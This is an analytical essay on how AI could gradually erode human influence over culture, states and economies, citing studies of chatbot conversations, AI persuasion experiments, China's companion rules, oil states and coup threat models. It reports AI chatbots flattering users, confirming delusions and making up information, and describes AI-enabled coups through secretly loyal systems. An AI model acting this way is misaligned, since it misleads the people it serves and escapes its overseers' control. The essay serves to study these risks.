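Obedience is a weak safeguard in culture because an AI that gives people what they ask for can change what they ask for next. Suppose a woman tells her news assistant that she wants a fifth of her feed to be stories that make her angry about politics. The assistant complies, she gets used to it, and each month she asks for half a percentage point more. After ten years, such stories make up four fifths of her feed. An inspector who compared her instructions with her feed would find that they matched every month.

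The assistant could remind her in the second year of what she said in the first. But another company's assistant might not, and she might well prefer that one. Companies competing for her attention then have a reason not to remind her, even if they would all be happy to do so under a common rule.

The best evidence about what people ask for comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Claude models screened out irrelevant conversations and rated the rest, from none to severe, for the risk that the chatbot would distort a user's picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that should express their own values. More than 95% of the ratings checked were within one level of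 a human rater's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

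In most of the conversations the researchers flagged, users wanted the answers they got. They asked whether they were right about a partner, or exactly what to text back, and rarely objected to the response. Some sent messages that Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others came to believe in conspiracies against them, and most of those users said they still believed this and expressed no regret.

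User ratings cast more doubt on the idea that pleasing people keeps them in charge. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. So an AI trained on user ratings may learn to avoid advice that backfires quickly, yet still be rewarded for flattering falsehoods that users never discover.

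The risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. The chatbot may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started giving ratings.

They also checked whether Anthropic's training method would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a standard preference model (a program that scores answers during training) to pick the best. This made little difference to how often the answers were disempowering. The prompts were artificial, but the result suggests that a company would have to target this problem specifically to correct it.

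### Arguing for somebody else

A person may also meet AIs that obey someone else. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test whether AI could change minds better than skilled humans. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical chat took 14 minutes.

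The AIs moved people's views by about 13 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. Ordinary members of the public managed 4.7 points and the winners of a three-week persuasion tournament 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3, even though they chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. Most of the debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The gap between the debaters and the AI narrowed from 6 points to about 4.

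The AI won mostly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders gave them false information.

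In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years.

This looks like the faster cultural evolution that Kulveit and colleagues describe, on the scale of a single chat, since the AI's advantage came from speed and volume rather than strange machine tastes. But when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 13 points to about 2, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, and nobody knows whether the effects of hundreds add up. The participants had also signed up for a paid study, and most people don't give a stranger's argument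 14 minutes of attention.

Equal access to persuasive AI might not give everyone equal influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a dispute use the best systems, the companies that build them can influence the result by choosing which positions their models will argue for, which would matter especially in elections. But cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one, and people who hear more arguments may become better informed if the claims are true.

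### Can people hold on to their own views?

One reply is that people can choose AIs that serve their considered views over their passing ones. The woman with the news assistant could tell it in the first month never to go above a fifth without a long talk first. For this to work, she would have to let the assistant refuse her later, which would make it slightly less obedient, like an AI that keeps its owner's contracts even when she wants to break them. Many people already do something similar when they ask a friend to hold their cigarettes.

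Companies could probably build such an assistant. In the test with 360 prompts, Claude often produced replies that left the decision with the user, though the preference model sometimes rated other replies higher. Demand is less certain, because the thumbs-up data suggest that many people enjoy the other kind of reply more.

Considered views are also hard to identify. Kulveit and colleagues admit that culture both shapes and reflects preferences, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. People's values have always changed, often in ways they were later glad about. Regret is a sensible test for a bad change, but it fails when the change is so thorough that people no longer hold the values that would make them regret it.

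Another reply is that people have adapted to every earlier medium. Kulveit and colleagues call these adaptations "antibodies", such as the public's growing awareness of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. They think AI will produce new dangers faster than people can learn about them. But AI could also speed up the defence. Someone facing a persuader who makes 37 claims in 14 minutes can't check them all, but her own assistant could check them before she finished reading. If every AI serves its principal, she has an honest fact-checker working for her, which no earlier audience had.

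This is a good reason to expect people to cope with lies. It is less reassuring about tastes, because she has to want the help, and there is no fact to check when an assistant gives her a feed she finds irresistible. Telling people they are dealing with an AI may not do much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

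### Flourishing at the margins

AI may also make human culture richer by making creative work easier. A teenager could make a film in a language with 5,000 speakers, and a songwriter could use machines to produce a full orchestral recording. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but argue that human culture could flourish more than ever while becoming marginal. They compare it to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who now have better tools for traditional art, wider reach through digital media and stronger ties between tribes, but little influence within modern states.

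The comparison shows that the two conditions can coexist, so a boom in human art would not prove that people still steer culture. It is much less useful for understanding how they might lose that ability. Indigenous peoples became marginal because governments and settlers took their land, broke treaties and sent children to schools that punished them for speaking their own languages, not because their neighbours' songs were more appealing. This was deliberate, often violent, and done by people with interests of their own, which makes it closer to conquest than to gradual disempowerment.

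The comparison also implies a dominant culture that belongs to somebody else. If AIs only make what their principals want, most machine-made culture is still for people, so it is less clear what the dominant culture would be. The best candidate is probably culture that a few principals pay for, such as advertising, propaganda and the house style of a few large companies. Another is material that AIs write for other AIs to read, such as product listings. In both cases people would still enjoy their own songs and stories, as Indigenous artists do, but would have much less say over the beliefs and habits that shape laws and markets.

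### China's rules on companions

China has adopted the most ambitious remedy so far. On 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published rules on AI services that interact like humans. The rules took effect on 15 July. Xinhua reports in *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) that they cover services offering "sustained emotional interaction" and exempt tools for customer service, work, education and research.

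China's new rules require providers of AI companion services to detect emotional distress and step in during a crisis. Providers must also show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a pop-up when a user seems dependent. Zhang (2026), in *China bans AI companion services for minors under new rules*, reports that providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or romantic partners. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use these services. Xinhua links the rules to worries about the young, citing a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over a fifth wanted to chat only with AI.

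EFE's *China endurece la regulación de servicios de IA* describes rules that forbid AI services from pleasing users excessively or manipulating their emotions in ways that lead them into unreasonable decisions. The ban on excessive pleasing is unusual in consumer law, which mostly protects people from products that don't do what they want. Because the ban binds every provider in the country, a company that complies doesn't lose customers to a more flattering rival.

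The fines are small. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*, a Turkish newspaper report based on Bloomberg, puts them at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, rising to 200,000 (roughly $30,000) for serious harm to a user's life or health. Regulators can also close a service or stop it from signing up new users, and this threat seems to matter more. ByteDance and Alibaba announced in early July that they would shut down the custom AI agents in their apps Doubao and Qwen. Many heavy users of companion services objected to the new rules, as one would expect when a government restricts something people like.

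The rules have been in force for less than three months, so it is too early to know whether people depend less on their companions. They also leave large gaps. The risky conversations in *Who's in Charge?* took place on a general-purpose assistant, and a regulator might see many of them as ordinary requests for advice. The rules don't cover AIs that choose products, papers or films for people. And a ban on excessive pleasing requires officials to decide when a person's wishes are bad for them. This gives people more control over their lives only if the officials have some reason to care what those people think.

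## States that no longer depend on their citizens

Officials who enforce China's rules on AI companions have more reason to care what citizens think if the state needs those citizens to function. Every large state so far has depended on its population for money, force and administration. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence has done a lot to keep governments roughly in line with what citizens want. They think a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep representing its citizens.

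Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) describes how Europe's states came to depend on their people over a thousand years of war. Rulers needed grain, coin and young men for their armies, and these belonged to people who could hide them, move away or revolt. Rulers who couldn't simply take what they wanted had to bargain for it. Over the centuries they made concessions that few of them had planned, including assemblies that voted on taxes, courts that heard complaints against officials and, much later, pensions and the vote. Tilly also noted that many states that became independent after 1945 had skipped much of this bargaining because a superpower sent their armies money and weapons.

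### Money, force and administration

Taxes give a government a selfish reason to want productive citizens. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $10,000 per student and raises the student's lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a 30% tax rate, the treasury gets back $15,000, so even a government that cares only about revenue should fund it. If AI does most jobs and the same year of schooling raises lifetime earnings by only $10,000, the treasury gets back $3,000 and loses $7,000, so the government needs some other reason to fund schools.

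*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this reasoning to roads, courts, free speech and safety nets, all of which help people earn money that a state can tax. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country (mostly rich democracies) in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. Drago and Laine suggest watching for ordinary states whose revenue starts to look like that of these two oil producers. Revenue figures could mislead, though. If a government paid everyone a basic income and collected a fifth of it back in sales tax, it would seem to get part of its revenue from households, but that money would have come from the treasury.

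Money can't be the only reason states look after their citizens, because rich democracies spend enormous sums on pensioners who will never repay them. Pensioners vote, and Drago and Laine accept that states also care about people who can affect their hold on power. So the loss of tax revenue harms citizens most if they also lose their political leverage.

Citizens have leverage over a ruler who needs them as soldiers and police, because they can refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers joined the crowds they had been ordered to disperse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police, soldiers and militia assembled by the East German government did not fire on them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. This check often fails. In May 1989, a Chinese general refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law, but other commanders forced their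 way in in early June. Still, a ruler who needs thousands of soldiers has to worry about how many will refuse. If he needs only twenty people to direct obedient machines, he can choose people he trusts not to refuse, such as members of his own family.

Military technology has shifted power between rulers and people before. Drago and Laine cite *Anarchy as Architect*, in which McInnes and colleagues (2024) argue that bronze weapons favoured small elites because bronze was scarce, while iron let rulers arm much of the population, which spread power more widely. AI weapons could have either effect. A village could afford a drone, but a state can build millions of them and watch the village for signs of trouble. Drago and Laine predict that surveillance and drones will favour the state.

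Administration is a less visible check on government. A law has no effect until somebody applies it, and so far that has taken thousands of clerks, inspectors and judges, who can each interpret it a little, work slowly, resign or tell a journalist. Drago and Laine use the sociologist Michael Mann's idea of infrastructural power, a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. If obedient AI replaces the clerks, this power grows, because every office carries out each order exactly as the minister gave it.

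Officials who use their own judgement can harm people. Registrars in the American South used theirs to keep Black citizens from voting, and officials in many countries use it to collect bribes. An honest machine that follows a fair law would be better than either, but the danger is that it would follow an unfair law just as well.

Part of this has already happened in the Netherlands. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* recounts how automated welfare checks led the Dutch state to falsely accuse more than 20,000 families of fraud. Officials were still involved, and at least one government lawyer warned in 2017 that the tax office was treating parents unlawfully, but her superiors set the warning aside. The officials' discretion did little good, and it eventually took the efforts of parliament, journalists and the families themselves to make a difference. The scandal brought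 down the cabinet in January 2021.

### What oil states show

The rentier state, which lives on income from oil or a similar resource instead of taxes on what its people produce, is the closest thing to a test of the dependence argument. Such a state can neglect its citizens without losing its revenue, but it can also afford to buy their loyalty, so it isn't obvious in advance how it will treat them.

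Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades afterwards. In Oman, child deaths per thousand live births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

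Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats each ruler faced. Elites want to stay in power, and they share the money when they think people might otherwise overthrow them. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took over in 1970 during an armed rebellion in the south. On this account, he no longer needed his people's taxes but still needed them not to join the rebels, which was reason enough to build hospitals. This is good evidence for the dependence argument, but oil is a mild test of it, since an obedient army and good surveillance would have removed his remaining reason to share the money.

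Comparisons across many countries are more contested. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross found that oil states in the developing world were about 50% more likely than other developing states to be autocracies, and argued that this gap opened only around 1980. But oil states differ from others in many ways besides oil. Autocrats ruled the Arabian peninsula long before anyone drilled there, so comparing Saudi Arabia with India might make oil look like the cause of an autocracy that is much older.

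*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) compared each country with itself over time, using records that went back as far as 1800, to test whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil, gas and minerals. They generally didn't, and many of the results pointed slightly the other way. The paper also compared resource-rich countries with similar ones that had no such wealth, because oil might keep an autocracy from changing, and comparing that country only with its own past would miss the effect.

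Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the long record mixes two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, after which oil wealth did seem to make transitions to democracy less likely. If they are right, having oil matters much less than whether the money goes straight to the ruler. Similarly, profits from AI might go to a ministry that owns the data centres or to companies that the state has to tax, and the two arrangements would probably have different effects.

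Existing democracies seem to cope with oil wealth much better than autocracies do. Drago and Laine report a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

### Why Norway is a hard case

Norway has had enormous oil income for half a century and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the oil money, holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, according to Drago and Laine. This suggests that having revenue that doesn't come from taxing citizens is not enough on its own to make a government stop caring about them.

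The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, has explained why other countries may struggle to copy Norway. When companies found oil there in 1969, the country had been a stable democracy since 1905. It had capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a press that scrutinized the government. Voters could therefore see where the oil money was going and remove a government that wasted it. A country that builds these institutions after the money arrives has to persuade the people who already control the money to accept them.

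This supports the view that present-day democracies will survive advanced AI, since many of them have institutions like Norway's. But Norway never stopped needing its people. About 70% of state revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff the rigs, the ministries and the army. Norway shows that good institutions can manage a large flow of unearned money while most of implicit alignment is still in place, but nobody has seen whether those institutions would hold if implicit alignment disappeared.

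Kuwait comes somewhat closer to testing that. It depends on oil far more than Norway does, yet it established an elected parliament in 1963, which does not fit well with a simple version of the oil curse. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament, which had quarrelled with his governments for decades, and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Voters could not threaten to withhold taxes to defend the parliament. However, it never had the power to choose the government, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen in Norway.

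Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop its people's skills while the oil money lasts, because oil runs out and buyers may stop wanting it. Drago and Laine point out that a state living on AI income would have no such reason. But a booming AI economy would make it easier to provide for everyone. If a comfortable life for all citizens costs a fifth of today's output, it would cost only a fiftieth once output had grown tenfold. A ruler who cared about his people even slightly might pay for that, and they would live well under a government they could not change.

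### Who gains when the public loses

The main accounts of states and AI disagree on whether the influence that citizens lose goes to a few people or to nobody, and some give both answers within a few pages. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* uses an arms race as an example of influence going to nobody.

Drago and Laine mostly describe a concentration of wealth and power. In their account, states and companies that own the AI lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, while those in charge keep control and grow much richer. They expect human owners to take most of the value, "at least for a while". The remedy would then be to make the powerful share, which is hard, but it is at least clear who would have to do so.

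But they also argue that a state which taxed AI heavily to support its people could fall behind states that didn't. Even generous rulers might then be unable to provide that support, and nobody would get what they want. The finance minister in the trading country is in the same position. They borrow a model from McInnes and colleagues in which a government can choose only among forms of society strong enough to survive competition, and a new technology may widen the gap between the strongest forms and those in which people live best. Drago and Laine also imagine parts of the economy running in loops that bypass human consumers, which would be a loss for people in general.

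Coups are the clearest case of concentration. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI would let a small group, or even one person, seize power without the broad cooperation that coups have always needed. They describe three dangers:

- Singular loyalty. A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to him.

- Secret loyalty. Somebody who helps to build the systems makes them serve him while they appear to serve the government. Every ministry could be running on AI that obeys a principal whom no minister knows about.

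- Exclusive access. A few people in a company or government control far more capable AI than anyone else, and use it to plan, hack and develop weapons.

Perfectly obedient AI is a safeguard against AI takeover, but it can also help a would-be dictator. If a general who has always refused illegal orders retires and an AI that never refuses replaces him, a plotter faces one less obstacle, even though the AI works as designed. Davidson and colleagues want military and government AI to refuse to take part in a coup, auditors to look for secret loyalties, and several bodies to share access to the strongest systems. An AI that refuses an illegal order from the president is still obedient if its principal is the state as a whole. But somebody then has to decide in advance who speaks for the state when its parts disagree, and a constitution that is vague on this point would not settle the question.

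Even ordinary, well-meant automation can make a later coup easier. If a government replaces most of its soldiers with machines to save money, its successor inherits an army that doesn't refuse orders.

### Counting the people a decision needs

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, proposes a way to measure how far a state has stopped depending on its citizens. It uses social choice theory, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes as the study of how to combine voters' conflicting preferences into a compromise.

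Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the decisive coalition. In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive between two options if the group picks the first option whenever everyone in the coalition prefers it, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. Moon and Boudreaux track over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them. They treat Boudreaux's three routes to lost agency as changes in these measures. People may drop out of the deciding group, AIs may join it, or AIs may control which options reach it.

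Suppose a town council has five seats and decides by simple majority. Its minimal decisive coalitions, the smallest groups that can pass a measure on their own, are the ten possible groups of three members. Now suppose AI systems take over the seats one at a time.

| Seats held by AI | Groups of three with only people | Mixed groups of three | Groups of three with only AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
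| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every row has ten minimal coalitions of three members, but their composition changes as AIs gain seats. The first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, although people still hold four seats. With two AI seats, the three people can still outvote the AIs if they all agree. With three AI seats, people can't, and the AIs can pass anything without them.

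If the AIs vote according to their own aims, the table shows a loss of human control. If they obey principals, it doesn't show who has lost control. Suppose each of the three AI members votes exactly as a different absent resident has told it to. Residents then still decide everything. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) argues for something like this on a national scale, with AI that learns a citizen's views and votes for her on every issue, and suggests that it could make government more representative, as long as people's democratic instincts survive. But if all three AI members obey the mayor, she controls the council. The seats are divided the same way in both cases, so in a world of obedient AIs one would have to count the principals behind the votes.

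Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides every choice. If a council has only one remaining voter, that coalition is one person, so the end state includes human dictatorship as well as rule by machines. The number of minimal coalitions has to be read alongside the other two measures, because a unanimity rule also leaves only one minimal coalition, which contains everybody.

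Control of the agenda can matter more than a vote. Three councillors must spend a surplus on a clinic, a school or a road. Ana ranks them clinic, school, road; Ben ranks them school, road, clinic; and Cleo ranks them road, clinic, school. The clinic beats the school, the school beats the road, and the road beats the clinic, each by two votes to one. If the council votes on two projects first and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins. The mayor's AI can give her any of the three projects by choosing the order, yet the council would still appear in the table above as under full human control. The AI hides nothing from the councillors, and they vote honestly.

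Not every group has preferences that run in a circle like this. Leaving options out works more generally, and Boudreaux thinks it would be almost invisible because people wouldn't know what they had missed. If the councillors had their own obedient assistant, Ana could ask it to list everything the mayor's shortlist omitted, but that would not give her the right to put those projects to a vote.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) describes other changes that a count of coalitions would probably miss, such as how much effort it takes to participate in politics and how faithfully institutions process what the public tells them. In the trading country, every family's assistant writes to the council. Writing a letter used to take an evening, so fifty letters about a bus route meant that fifty people cared about it. Once each household can send a well-argued letter about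 everything, the council learns much less from the letters and will probably ask an AI to summarise them.

In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, an interview that RAND published in June 2026, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to undo all this: AIs in control would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be very costly. Obedient AIs would weaken the first reason because they would step aside when their principals asked, though the principals would still have to ask. The other two reasons apply even to a government that sincerely wants its officials back.

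### What governments have handed over so far

No large state in 2026 could raise its revenue, fight a war or run its offices without its population. Governments have delegated many tasks to AI, mostly for routine administrative reasons, but they have handed over little final authority.

Some of the worst cases involved quite simple software. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare payments with averaged income figures and sent people demands for money they often did not owe. The state raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and a royal commission later condemned the scheme. Ministers and officials had stopped requiring human judgement even though the software was too crude to replace it, which supports Boudreaux's view that how institutions use AI matters as well as its abilities.

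Albania has gone further, at least in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over decisions on public contracts to prevent bribery. Rama kept formal responsibility for it. If Diella works as he promised, officials will no longer be able to award contracts corruptly, which most Albanians would welcome. But it will also replace the officials who could have refused an improper contract, and the government can change Diella's instructions.

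Figures on the wider trend are poor. The American government's inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses of AI at federal agencies, but it counted a translation tool and a system that selects people for investigation as one use each. Boudreaux suggests better measures, such as how often officials override an AI recommendation, how long they have to consider it and how many kinds of decision one system handles. He and Moon are developing "agency audits" that would examine such questions for each new model. Without them, a government could report that a person approves every decision even if its officials approve whatever the AI recommends.

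Noema suggests why such a change might meet little resistance. Citizens in a democracy already vote only every few years and leave daily decisions to officials and experts, so they may not feel a loss when a machine replaces an expert they have never met. But the expert was also a citizen, who paid taxes, lived under the rules she applied and could vote against the minister.

### Keeping some jobs for people

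Governments could decide that people must keep certain jobs even when machines do them better. The clearest international example is the November 2024 agreement between the leaders of the United States and China that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) calls it modest in scope but a possible basis for further restraint. The agreement does little for citizens' influence, because a president with sole authority to launch missiles would satisfy it.

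Moon and Boudreaux recommend wider protection, asking policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in the decisive coalitions for elections and other democratic decisions, military operations and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to check whether they could return to human decision-making, which requires keeping people who know how to make the decisions. The Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* argues that the United States needs federal law because, without it, AI will leave the public unable to understand how power is exercised and weaken both accountability and people's own reasoning.

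The best reason to reserve some government jobs for people is that people can refuse orders. This suggests reserving the jobs in which refusals have mattered most, such as using force on citizens, arresting and prosecuting them, and counting their votes. The number of people matters as well. If one officer approves every arrest in the country, a ruler has to win over only that officer, but if 50,000 police officers each make their own arrests, he has to win over most of them, and they live among the people they would be arresting.

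Reserving a job for a person also does little good if she can't do it properly. An official who has to approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She will learn that the machine is usually right, and a supervisor will ask why she is slower than her colleagues. A rule requiring a human signature could make things worse, since the state could blame her for decisions she had no time to consider. The rule would help only if it also limited her caseload, protected her when she says no and gave her enough practice to judge for herself.

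All of this costs money, and a neighbouring state that doesn't do it will have a cheaper army and civil service. It may also make decisions slower and sometimes worse, and people waiting for an operation or a benefit payment might reasonably prefer the machine. That is a good argument for reserving a few jobs for people instead of most of them. The Dutch families would probably have gained from a person with time to read their files, but few people would miss human discretion in renewing a driving licence.

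A law that reserves jobs for people doesn't make a state need them. A king who could clear a square only with soldiers could not end his dependence on them by decree, but a government that keeps human soldiers only because a law requires it can repeal the law. Such a law therefore works best if people adopt it while the state still depends on them, and if changing it takes the consent of many separate groups. Governments could also instruct military AI to refuse any order to do a reserved job, whoever gives it, until those groups have agreed to the change, though the person in charge would have to accept this limit before he had any reason to regret it.

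## How losses in one area spread, and what pushes back

People who lose influence in one area may hope to win it back through another. Families that lose their wages can vote for a government that supports them, and a public that dislikes what machines do to its culture can demand laws about it. Checks like these work today: governments fine companies, newspapers bring down ministers, and customers abandon firms that disgust them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken all of them, for three reasons:

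1. Influence between areas is indifferent to human values. The channels that let a good government restrain a bad company also let a bad company corrupt a good government.

2. Using one area to repair another can shift the burden. People then depend more heavily on the area that does the repairing, which may be in trouble itself.

3. The same incentives act on every area. Firms, ministries and families all have reasons to hand work to AI, so the areas may fail together without anyone planning it.

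To show that these channels work whether or not they serve people's interests, *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its profits to influence politicians and public attitudes. The example supports the point only partly, since people eventually used the same channels against the industry. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and roughly one in ten do now, after governments taxed cigarettes and restricted advertising. In 1998, 46 states won a settlement of around $200 billion from tobacco companies, having sued over the cost of treating sick smokers. People can therefore use these channels to correct harm, but this correction took more than thirty years, and the states had a financial reason to sue.

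AI could make influence between areas more one-sided. Kulveit and colleagues note that a cultural stigma can cripple an industry by making it hard to recruit talented people, but an industry staffed by AI doesn't have to recruit them. That industry could still buy lobbyists, advertising and newspapers. Most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI.

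### Repairing incomes through the state

Income support can shift a burden. In the imaginary economy that produced $100 of goods, AI cut workers' income from $60 to $10 and raised owners' income from $40 to $90. Suppose a government taxes the owners $50 and pays it to the workers. Both groups then have and spend what they did before automation, so household spending seems fully restored.

The workers' position is very different, though. A general strike, which would once have stopped production, would now stop perhaps a tenth of it, and the government could respond by withholding five sixths of the strikers' income. A worker whose boss mistreated her could once look for another job, but she has no alternative to the treasury. If it starts paying only people who stay away from protests, she has to choose between protesting and most of her income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state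 has gained influence over people in this situation, who have lost their economic influence over it.

Voters might protect the payments, as pensioners do now. Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, offers a small test. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the dividend during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore the full payment, but the legislature kept paying less than the old formula required. The dividend survived, which is some evidence that voters can protect such payments. But people who live on such a payment would have much more to lose from a veto than Alaskans did, and less to bargain with.

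The form of payment also matters. Households that own shares keep receiving money unless the government confiscates the shares, whereas a benefit that legislators must approve each year ends if they do nothing. Giving people capital therefore shifts less of the burden onto the state than giving them an income, although the state still has to enforce their property rights.

Culture has the same problem, because a government that polices how AI influences people's beliefs gains power over what citizens know about the government. Giving citizens more direct power over the state also leaves the state more exposed to whatever changes their minds. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues are unsure whether direct democracy would satisfy people better in the long run.

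### Assuming that another area will hold

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit writes that people often answer the argument by moving the problem elsewhere, which he calls a shell game. When he tells them that automation could take away their economic power, they say the state will redistribute. When he explains why states may stop responding to them, they say democratic institutions and cultural values will prevent it. When he turns to culture, they suggest a remedy from economics or government. Each reply is reasonable on its own. He heard such replies most often from specialists in one area, who had good tools for that area and assumed the other areas were working normally.

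Alignment researchers often told him that future aligned AIs would solve the problem. He replied that the most capable AIs will probably come from powerful companies and governments, rather than being faithful representatives that individuals run in their garages. By then, weaker AIs will already have changed how those institutions work. Even if AIs are obedient, very few ordinary people could be among the principals who matter.

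Kulveit presents all this as a subjective account, and the way people dodge an argument is little evidence that the argument is right. A critic could also make the reply he dislikes honestly, by saying which area will hold and for how long. If voting stays effective for thirty years after wages collapse, voters have that long to secure a share of the capital. One reader commented on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that people are usually short-sighted but do sometimes consider the consequences and act against their local incentives.

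### Conflict and collective action

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, develops that objection much further in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. The people in them are "relatively static onlookers" who move towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He traces this flaw to technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as opening a door that people can decide whether to walk through.

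Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events:

- Interpretation. People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it is failing, and fear of AI could similarly change AI's course before the technology has had much effect.

- Mobilisation and countermobilisation. Beliefs can turn into organised action, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, or when Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost out to it.

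- Path dependence and lock-in. Early choices can become very hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a fight over the width of railway tracks, and early rules about AI might last as long.

- Divergence between countries. The European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, so AI may spread at different speeds and have different effects. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global.

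- Attachment and reactance. People may bond with AI companions and defend them, or rebel against systems that seem to take away a freedom they value.

These mechanisms lead to his main idea, the social singularity. This is the point at which people's reactions to an expected technological singularity become strong enough to redirect AI's development. A technological singularity is a threshold in AI itself, such as machines that rapidly improve themselves. Ordinary protest or a delayed regulation doesn't count as a social singularity. The social singularity could come first and might even prevent the technological one, in which case people's reactions to the prediction would have made it false.

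Jedlička's charge that gradual scenarios contain only harmful feedback is somewhat too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes, oversight laws and cultural resistance to AI, but expect most such limits to be stopgaps. They also cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argues that economic and military competition can limit where a society ends up even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while, since those who make them may lose out to those who don't. Still, Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues show that attempts to use one area to repair another can backfire without estimating how often they would, or how hard people would fight.

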